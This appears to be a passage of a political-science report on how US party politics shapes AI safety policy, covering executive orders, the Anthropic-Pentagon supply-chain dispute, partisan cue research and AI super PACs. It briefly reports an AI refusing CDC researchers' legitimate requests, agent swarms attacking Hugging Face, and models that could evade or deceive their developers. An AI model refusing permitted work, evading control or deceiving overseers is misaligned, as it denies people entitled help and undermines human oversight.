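The effective altruism label discredits AI safety through its supporters, while the charge of censorship targets the term itself. Companies use "safety" both for limiting what a chatbot may say, such as having it refuse to write a racist joke, and for preventing catastrophes, for example by checking whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. A person can easily want companies to prevent catastrophes and still resent limits on chatbots' speech.

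Preventing offensive output and preventing dangerous misuse are hard to separate in practice. Developers use much the same techniques to train a model to refuse requests for offensive jokes and for nerve agent recipes, and users see similar polite refusals. Someone whose chatbot has lectured them about a joke has little reason to trust the company when it says another refusal protects the public.

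Republicans already had an explanation for such refusals. Their leaders had long described the removal of social media posts as biased and a threat to free speech (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*). In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and Google suspended its generation of images of people. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The mistake had nothing to do with dangerous abilities, but it became an easily understood example of "woke AI".

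### What changed in official policy

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct private industry, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and test results to the Commerce Department. The reporting threshold was 10^26 training operations, the number Hawley and Blumenthal later put in S. 2938. The order listed the dangers as weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and models that evade human control.

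Biden's order also addressed discrimination in hiring, housing and public benefits, and labels for AI-generated content. It did not restrict what a chatbot could say to the public. But its definition of "red-teaming", which means attacking a system to find its flaws, covered "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as dangerous behavior. Critics had some basis for saying the order mixed the two meanings of safety.

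In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party said it would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of others. Three days later he signed a new order calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and had his advisers review everything agencies had done under the old one. The administration said it wanted to promote innovation and prevent bias, but the revocation also ended the requirement that companies report tests for dangerous abilities. It did not close the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up in late 2023 and which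 had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Vice President JD Vance repeated the complaint on February 11 at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He recalled image generators that had shown George Washington as Black, and promised that American AI would not become a tool of censorship. The dangers he discussed were mostly hostile governments stealing or misusing AI. He conceded that not all safety concerns should "go out the window", but proposed no tests.

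In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". Under its new instructions, the center kept most of its testing work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating their models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

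Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on July 23. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A company that breaks these terms and loses its contract may have to pay for removing its model. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers in its pictures. The order does not cover models sold to the public, and it has no provisions on dangerous abilities.

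The administration's AI Action Plan came out on the same day. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* described it as putting innovation ahead of guardrails and safety. That is a fair account of its emphasis, but the plan also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also recommended removing misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk.

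By the summer of 2025, Trump's officials had separated the two meanings of safety, rejecting the work on fairness and misinformation but keeping the tests for weapons and hacking. The main loss for people worried about catastrophe was that developers no longer had to report anything. The administration still judged what chatbots say. When CAISI tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's models that September, it measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives as well as how easily they helped with malicious requests.

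### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic was an established military supplier when it fell out with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. These facts come from Judge Rita Lin's final ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

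Military users had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers and could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic depended on the Pentagon to follow these terms, because it could not see or block the military's requests to Claude.

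In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for every AI contract, under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism".

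Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Pentagon officials replied that the military already did not permit either use, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. The wording still mattered, because if Congress or the Pentagon changed the rules, the meaning of "all lawful uses" would change too, while Anthropic's two bans would stay the same.

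The Pentagon's best argument was about control in an emergency. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Commanders could hardly accept that in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, made a similar point about the uncertainty when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". A company that disliked the terms was free to decline the work, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

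Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, since one implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the other that it was essential to it. Amodei answered on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

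Trump announced the punishment on Truth Social more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company on X of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He also barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense, and promised a "more patriotic" replacement.

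Neither man accused Claude of lecturing users or distorting history. Republicans had used "woke" to describe chatbots' speech, but Trump applied it to a company that refused to let its product be used to kill people without human control or to spy on Americans. The limit on spying should appeal to many on the right, including Humans First, whose charter opposes unconstitutional surveillance.

The State and Treasury departments and many other agencies began dropping Claude within days. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

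### What the courts decided

Anthropic won first in California, where Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and rejected "the Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. In a separate order that day, Lin (2026) clarified that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to other suppliers.

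Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and no longer claimed that Anthropic could tamper with it once the military had installed it. The government's remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that criticized them in the press. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

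The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case about the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). It upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | FASCSA |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate one |
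| Hostile intent required | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation canceled | Designation stands |

The appeals court did not reject Lin's reading of the first law, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. But the two courts looked at the same events and disagreed about the motive. Michael's own memorandum makes Lin's account more convincing, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The majority could reply that the failed negotiations would have led to some kind of exclusion even if Anthropic had kept quiet.

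The appeals court majority worried that Claude might fail troops in battle, and part of its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin had found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

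The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in its critical account *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk too. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November.

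For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but contractors do not have to remove it unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The government has not treated the company as a saboteur in other respects. US forces used Claude during the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and in April the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. Michael still called the company "definitely" a supply chain risk on CNBC on November 20, the day after its shares began trading, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steve Bannon complained about the timing.

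### Whether the dispute made safety a party question

The president and the defense secretary had given Republicans a clear party cue about Anthropic. Amodei also saw the dispute in party terms. In a leaked memo to staff, he said the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits on military use. In November a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the threat from frontier AI when it urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

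Legal support for Anthropic was much more politically mixed. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior military officers and a group of Catholic theologians. Dean Ball, the critic of S. 2938, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation each joined one. The Computer & Communications Industry Association also took Anthropic's side, although it wants federal law to override state AI rules. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, is a Republican appointee.

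These allies were mostly defending free speech and fair treatment of contractors, though, and many of them would oppose mandatory testing of AI models. Few were politicians who had to face Republican primary voters. Their briefs are good evidence that the right had not united behind the punishment, but little evidence of how much the right supported AI safety.

The dispute made Anthropic a partisan target and probably made Republican officials more wary of its safety proposals. The evidence that it made safety testing itself a partisan issue is weak, because Anthropic's two restrictions concerned how a customer used its model, and no one was arguing about whether to test models for dangerous abilities. The dispute may have a bigger effect on other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and those suppliers now know what can happen to a company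 that does.

### Speech rules, safety tests and the word "security"

Polls suggest that voters distinguish between the two meanings of safety. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about four reasons for adjusting AI output. In both countries, accuracy and safety had the strongest support, while correcting bias and promoting an ideal society had less. Political ideology mattered more in the United States when the purpose was to promote an ideal. But the survey defined safety in terms such as blocking instructions for weapons and protecting privacy, so it shows support for limits on dangerous answers but doesn't show whether people support government tests of frontier models.

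Democrats and Republicans had already divided over speech rules. In Pew Research Center surveys, they were about equally likely in 2018 to say the government should restrict false information online, even if that limited freedom of information. By 2023, 70% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said so. By contrast, most Republicans in Shor's poll wanted immediate government action on AI. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that opponents of a testing bill gain by making it sound like a speech rule.

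Many advocates have responded by saying "security" instead, as in the name of Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new wording has probably helped in the United States, since CAISI kept its tests for weapons and hacking by describing them as national security work. Nobody appears to have tested whether "security" wins more Republican support than "safety" for the same bill.

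The new word, "security," also narrows the subject, because it usually means protection from enemies, such as a terrorist who wants a pathogen or a foreign government that steals a model's weights. Officials who think only about hostile people could neglect the risk of a model deceiving its own developers.

Anthropic's experience suggests another drawback of arguing for AI safety as a security matter. The company had a top secret clearance and a version of Claude built for national security customers, but the government still declared it a security risk. Courts also defer to the executive branch on national security, and for that reason the D.C. Circuit held that judges should resolve ambiguities in FASCSA in the government's favor. Advocates who make the security argument therefore give more weight to the president's judgment, including when he judges them to be a security risk.

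## How party leaders' signals can split voters

Republican leaders have told their voters in several ways to distrust people who warn about AI. The effect depends on how much voters take their opinions from politicians, which political scientists were studying long before ChatGPT. Climate change is their best-measured case of a scientific warning on which the American parties diverged.

### From a leader's position to a voter's opinion

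Party leaders' signals usually split voters in four steps. First, leaders of the two parties publicly take opposite positions. News organizations then report the issue as a dispute between the parties, so people who follow politics learn which party holds which position. Loyal supporters who are paying attention adopt their own party's position. Once most of them hold it, they begin to expect it of each other, and it becomes a sign of party identity.

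Much of the theory comes from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare summarize his model. People who pay more attention to politics receive more political messages. People accept or reject each message according to their party and values. When a pollster asks a question, they answer based on whatever considerations come to mind, so naming a president in the question can change the answer.

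Zaller drew two predictions from this. When leaders of both parties agree, support for their position rises with attention to politics, which he called the mainstream effect. When they disagree, attentive Democrats and Republicans move apart, which he called the polarization effect. His chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects* (put online in 2012) opens with a case of agreement. President Nixon surprised the country in 1971 by imposing wage and price controls, and commentators across the political spectrum immediately praised him.

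An invented example shows how the polarization effect works. Suppose there are 300 Democrats and 300 Republicans, and 60% of each party favors safety tests for frontier models. Democratic leaders support the tests and Republican leaders oppose them. In each party, a third of the members follow politics closely, and each person in that third has a 90% chance of hearing their leaders' view. The chance is 50% for another third and 10% for the last third. Half of those who hear their own leaders and disagree change their minds, and everyone ignores the other party's leaders.

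Among the 100 most attentive Republicans, 60 favor the tests at the start. Of these, 54 hear their leaders and 27 of those change their minds, which leaves 33 in favor. Among the 100 least attentive, 60 also favor the tests at the start, but only six of them hear the message and three change their minds, which leaves 57 in favor.

| Attention to politics | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Gap |
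|---|---|---|---|
| High | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| Medium | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Low | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| All | 70% | 45% | 25 points |

If both parties' leaders had backed the tests, the Republican column would have matched the Democratic one. The example also suggests that sorting on AI should appear first among people who follow politics closely, while a poll of everyone may still show a modest partisan gap.

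In *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz (2012) tested whether voters move toward their leaders' positions or choose leaders who already agree with them. A single poll can't separate these explanations, so he used panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once. He compared people's votes and opinions before and after an issue suddenly became prominent. If voters choose politicians by policy, people who disagree with their candidate on the issue should switch candidates.

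In *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz found that voters rarely chose politicians for their policies, even when the candidates took clear positions and the voters knew those positions. "Instead, I usually find the reverse," he writes in the introduction. People decided that they liked a politician for other reasons and then adopted the politician's policies. According to a University of California, Berkeley, news release, *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), he thinks voters do this "blindly", without needing to know the politician's general ideology. But he accepts that some voters care deeply about policy and says they seem to choose their candidate before the campaign begins.

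For example, Republicans traditionally supported free trade, but Republican voters moved toward protectionism after Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on the claim that China, Mexico and others were taking advantage of Americans (Cambridge Blog, *How do voters form their political preferences?*, 2023).

Leaders' influence has limits, though. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a later review of his own book, Zaller defends the core of the model but concedes that he underestimated opinions that leaders "cannot easily shape". Opinions about data centers may be among these. Trump has championed data centers, and in August 2026 he called people who oppose them "backwards and poor". In a Heatmap survey that month, 75% of the public opposed data centers in their communities, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. A majority that large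 must include many of Trump's voters.

### Climate change, the best-measured case

Democrats and Republicans responded to climate change in the same way when it first became a public issue, the political scientist Megan Mullin said on a Niskanen Center podcast, discussing her and Patrick Egan's review of 25 years of polling. The parties still differed little in 1997, before governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The table shows how the share of each party that blames warming mainly on human activity changed after that, using figures from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* and Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026).

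| Pollster and year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| Gallup, 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 points |
| Pew, 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 points |

Pew offers respondents more answer options and counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, so its numbers are not directly comparable with Gallup's. But Pew's gap has been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016, and the Republican share has not changed in that time, so most of the sorting must have happened before Trump became president.

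The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worry "a great deal" about climate change also grew, from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017. In 2026, only 6% of Republicans worried that much, the lowest share Gallup has found.

The partisan gap is wider among people with more education. In Pew Research Center's survey, 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree blamed human activity, compared with 63% of those with a high school diploma or less. Among Republicans, the share was about one in five at every level of education, but the more educated were more likely to blame natural patterns (48% compared with 29%). Zaller's polarization effect would produce a pattern like this if education is a rough guide to how much political news people take in.

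### Two studies of who moved opinion on climate

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, asked why American conservatives doubt the scientific consensus on climate change and evolution. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it made no difference to their doubts about evolution.

Following the news and doubting climate science could go together for other reasons, so Tesler looked for changes in what leaders were saying. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. He also compared countries and found that interest in politics predicted both conservatives' doubt and liberals' belief only in the United States. His national survey experiment suggested that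 Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it.

The 1990s finding is a problem for Saunders's view that voters sort by commitments they already hold. Attentive conservatives already disliked regulation then, yet they did not reject climate science. Saunders could reply that nobody had yet asked them to pay for a solution. Mullin describes research in which Republicans disliked the remedies for climate change and then came to doubt the problem. On that account, a proposal can trigger the doubt without a signal from a party leader.

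Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, studied which party's leaders influenced climate skepticism. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of skepticism, annual from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They used software to count each party's cues in news coverage and compared these counts with skepticism over time. Skepticism was more strongly associated with cues from Democrats than with cues from Republicans, even among Republican voters. They concluded that many Republicans were reacting against Democratic leaders, which is called out-party cue taking.

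The Breakthrough Institute's plain-language account, *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, explains why Democratic leaders' signals could plausibly have split voters on climate change. From the 1990s on, at least 90% of messages from Democratic leaders backed climate science or action on climate. Democrats at times appeared in more than half of climate stories, while Republicans' share fell to under 10%. Republicans' messages were often ambiguous. Fewer than 20% cast doubt on the science under George W. Bush, though over 40% opposed the science or climate policy in Barack Obama's second term. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, featured in more than half of Fox News stories about climate change in 2007, the year after his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out.

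Merkley and Stecula also tested the idea on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Republicans who saw a signal from Democratic politicians endorsing climate science reported more skepticism. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the comparison over time, because Democrats were also proposing costly climate policies in the years when they were most often in the news, and those policies could have made Republicans more skeptical too. But paid online workers do not represent the country, and the experiment measured only immediate reactions.

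The two studies can both be right. Republicans may have heard a clear signal from Democrats and very little from their own side. Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency in Trump's first term, sent them a signal from their own side that was hostile to climate science. The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018) reports that the share of Republicans who thought there was a scientific consensus on climate change fell from 53% to 42% in a year. It says that Pruitt probably contributed to the fall, and that more Republicans in Congress would have to defend the science to narrow the partisan gap.

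This evidence bears on the LessWrong polarization essay's claim that a popular cause loses nothing when one party champions it. Concern about climate change was popular in both parties when Gore took it up. Republicans then turned against it, although the country as a whole did not, and 64% of Americans now blame human activity for climate change. Losing Republican support matters because a law that needs 60 senators needs some Republican votes.

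### Why leaders did not sort evolution

Tesler's study uses evolution as a contrast. In his experiment, telling people about a growing consensus in Congress did not reduce their doubts about evolution, and conservatives who followed the news were no more likely to reject it than those who did not.

People doubt evolution mainly for religious reasons. *Why do people deny climate change?* (2014), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, describes work by the law professor Dan Kahan, who found that religious people tended to reject evolution however much they knew about science. On climate change, political identity mattered more than religion. Children usually learn what their church teaches about human origins long before they hear a senator's view, so politicians have little influence on that belief. Most people were taught nothing similar about carbon dioxide and were more likely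 to rely on people they trusted.

Evolution is an imperfect test because national politicians seldom campaign on it and so have not tried very hard to divide voters over it. But Tesler's experiment suggests that leaders have less influence where people already have a strong source of belief outside politics.

Catastrophic AI risk looks more like climate change in this respect, because hardly anyone grew up with a view on whether a model might deceive its developers. People do have strong beliefs about related subjects, including work, children, human dignity and the power of large companies. If a religious conservative is concerned about AI because they believe that machines must not replace people, a president can't easily remove that concern. But most voters have no such deep-rooted belief behind the specific idea that AI could escape human control.

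### The signals of autumn 2026

The most prominent warnings in September came from the industry. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over "the entire internet". Sam Altman agreed that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness" and asked the government for help with international coordination. Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), and Microsoft published its own code of conduct for keeping humans in control.

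Trump answered on September 14 with a series of posts on Truth Social. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX". He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He described opposition to AI and data centers as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever wanted regulation that could bankrupt them. He also called himself the "Hoax Buster", which Stan (2026) quoted in the headline *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*.

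The word "hoax" matters because Trump's supporters already know how to respond to it. According to The New Republic, Trump compared the alarm over AI to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia and to both of his impeachments. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reported that he later suggested the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax as well. A Republican who knew nothing about AI could immediately group the issue with disputes in which they had already sided with Trump out of loyalty.

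But the posts were less clear about AI itself. Trump claimed that his administration had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad, things". In June the administration had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. Trump also signed a new order on AI that month. A supporter could therefore conclude that AI was harmless, or that it was dangerous and Trump had it under control. The second conclusion would reduce support for a new law without reducing fear of AI.

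Some conservative coverage gave readers the opposing argument along with the president's cue. RedState's *Trump: 'Sick Conspiracy' Against AI and Data Centers Only Helps China* (2026) relayed Trump's posts and compared the panic about AI to Chinese propaganda. It also quoted Jacob Coxon's warning and a post by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. It ended by asking whether the critics had a valid point and what would happen if a Democrat won the White House.

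House Speaker Mike Johnson's objection to a moratorium was about China, so it doesn't require anyone to believe the danger is a hoax.

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, companies he had just accused of wanting to destroy their own industry. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press. Richard Blumenthal dismissed the accord the next day because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. But by signing it, Trump signaled to Republicans that he considered superintelligence serious enough to warrant outside auditing.

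On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The choice fits the administration's habit of treating AI as a security matter, and it gives Republicans a second figure from their own side whose job is based on the idea that AI needs watching.

Democratic leaders were sending a simpler message. The Sanders–Casar ban, Elizabeth Warren's support for a pause and Ro Khanna's licensing plan all involved tighter control of AI companies. If other presidential hopefuls compete with Khanna for primary voters who dislike the AI industry, the party's position will probably become clearer and stricter.

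### Which conditions for sorting AI meets

Partisan sorting requires leaders to disagree along party lines, and on AI they do so only partly. The president and the best-known Democrats on the issue now disagree about whether AI could escape human control. Other prominent Republicans send mixed signals. Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn support compulsory testing, Steve Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, and Ted Cruz has negotiated over a catastrophic-risk bill. Bannon reaches the attentive Republicans who, under Zaller's model, should shift their views first.

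In Merkley and Stecula's account, climate coverage included few Republican voices for years, so Republican voters mostly heard Democrats. On AI, they hear prominent Republicans on both sides. The most alarming warnings in September came from businessmen and researchers, not Democratic politicians, and one of the businessmen was Musk, who campaigned for Trump in 2024. That makes it harder for Republicans to hear the warnings as the other party's message. The administration's attacks on Anthropic as "woke" weaken this advantage for that company.

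News coverage of AI was still split among company statements, hacks and local fights over data centers, but it may become more partisan. Once Democrats run the Senate, they will choose the subjects and witnesses for its hearings, and reporters will quote Democratic chairs more often. If the climate findings apply to AI, this could push Republican voters away from AI safety even if Republican leaders say nothing new.

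People experience AI differently from climate change, because daily contact with AI is more constant than a warm winter. Many voters use chatbots at work, see their children use them or live near a planned data center. A politician who calls such effects imaginary will have trouble persuading those voters. Warm weather affects climate opinion only weakly and temporarily because, as Mullin points out, temperatures keep changing. Gallup found that after the unusually warm winters of 2012, 2016 and 2017, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about climate change rose by at least five points, but the gap between the parties persisted.

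Using a chatbot can teach people something about homework, jobs or bad advice, but not whether a frontier model could help build a weapon or evade its developers. Most people know about the Hugging Face breach only through the news. They depend on experts and leaders to judge these risks, as they do with the climate in 2100. Voters could keep agreeing across party lines about jobs and children while dividing by party over catastrophic AI risk.

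The proposed remedy may matter as much as the messenger. Graham Dixon, a communication researcher, told the Niskanen Center about a survey experiment in which he and his colleagues showed people different arguments about climate change. Information about the scientific consensus and a religious message both made little difference to conservatives, but a message about free-market solutions seemed to make them more accepting of the science, though it risked putting liberals off. Hawley's liability plan is closer to a free-market solution than a licensing agency is, since it would let companies build what they like but make them pay for damage. Republicans might more readily accept that AI is dangerous if they heard about the danger alongside such a remedy.

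### Missing experiments on AI

Nobody appears to have published a survey experiment that attaches a party cue to a policy on catastrophic AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who surveyed Americans and Germans about four kinds of limits on AI output. Supporters of the Democratic Party in the United States and of the Green Party in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to favor all four. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch consider this consistent with party cues because it matches what those parties' leaders say.

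It is also consistent with Saunders's view, since people who like regulation may join parties that promise it. Answers differed by gender as well as party, with women rating all four kinds of limit as more important than men did, most clearly for safety. Because the researchers did not tell respondents where any party stood, the survey can't show whether a leader could change these answers.

An experiment like the one that could test the effective altruist label would show this. Researchers would use S. 2938 as the bill, leave one group without a cue and tell each of the others one of these facts:

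- Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.
- Hawley sponsors the bill.
- Democratic senators support the bill.
- Hawley and Blumenthal sponsor it together.

If Zaller and Lenz are right, the first fact should lower Republican support and the second should raise it. If Republicans react to AI as Merkley and Stecula found they did to climate change, the third should lower their support even though it doesn't mention Trump. The fourth would test whether a Republican name can cancel the effect of a Democratic one. Researchers should ask separately how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, since Trump's posts could affect opinions about the bill but not about the danger.

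Such an experiment would now probably underestimate the effect of Trump's cue. Attentive Republicans have been able to read his view since September 14, so many people in the comparison group would already know it. A panel survey would avoid this problem only if a pollster had interviewed its members before that date.

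## How campaign money presses on both parties

Campaign ads are one way voters learn where a party stands, and money from outside groups gives politicians their own reasons to take a side. In 2026 two networks of super PACs, one favoring light regulation of AI and the other favoring more, tried to influence both parties. Each had separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, so it could have allies in whichever party won.

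### Two networks with two arms each

Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest political spending network, started in August 2025 and mainly wants one federal framework to override stricter state AI laws. Its lead committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and to American Mission, which spends on Republicans, according to Citation Needed, whose tracker uses Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors. One of the network's two leaders, Zac Moffatt, is a Republican digital strategist, and the other, Josh Vlasto, used to work for Democrats.

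Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The investor Ron Conway was the only Democratic donor the network named.

The model for the AI industry's campaign spending was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how an industry collects a very large fund, uses it to punish candidates who favor rules it dislikes, and gives money to allies and possible allies in both parties. If this works, the industry doesn't need to spend the fund in most races, because lawmakers who have watched a colleague lose will avoid the subject of regulation.

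Later in 2025, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Carson leads its Democratic arm, the Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Stewart leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. The parent organization, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret.

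Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit Public First Action in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's funding later reached $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic said the nonprofit could not use its gift on elections, Sledge reports, while Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own. Even with that condition, a gift that pays for staff and lobbying frees other donors' money for campaigns.

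A network with an arm for each party can use each party's language. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The ad's only reference to AI was a mention of technology investment to "defeat China". In Illinois's Democratic primaries, Think Big and the Jobs and Democracy PAC both opposed progressives who wanted fairly heavy regulation, according to an Associated Press article in Fortune (2026). One critic, Adam Green, complained that corporate money was being used to portray the candidates it backed as "fearless progressives".

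Ads like Gober's don't link a position on AI to either party, so they probably did little to sort voters by party on the issue. They influence the winning candidate, who knows who paid for them.

### Why the totals differ

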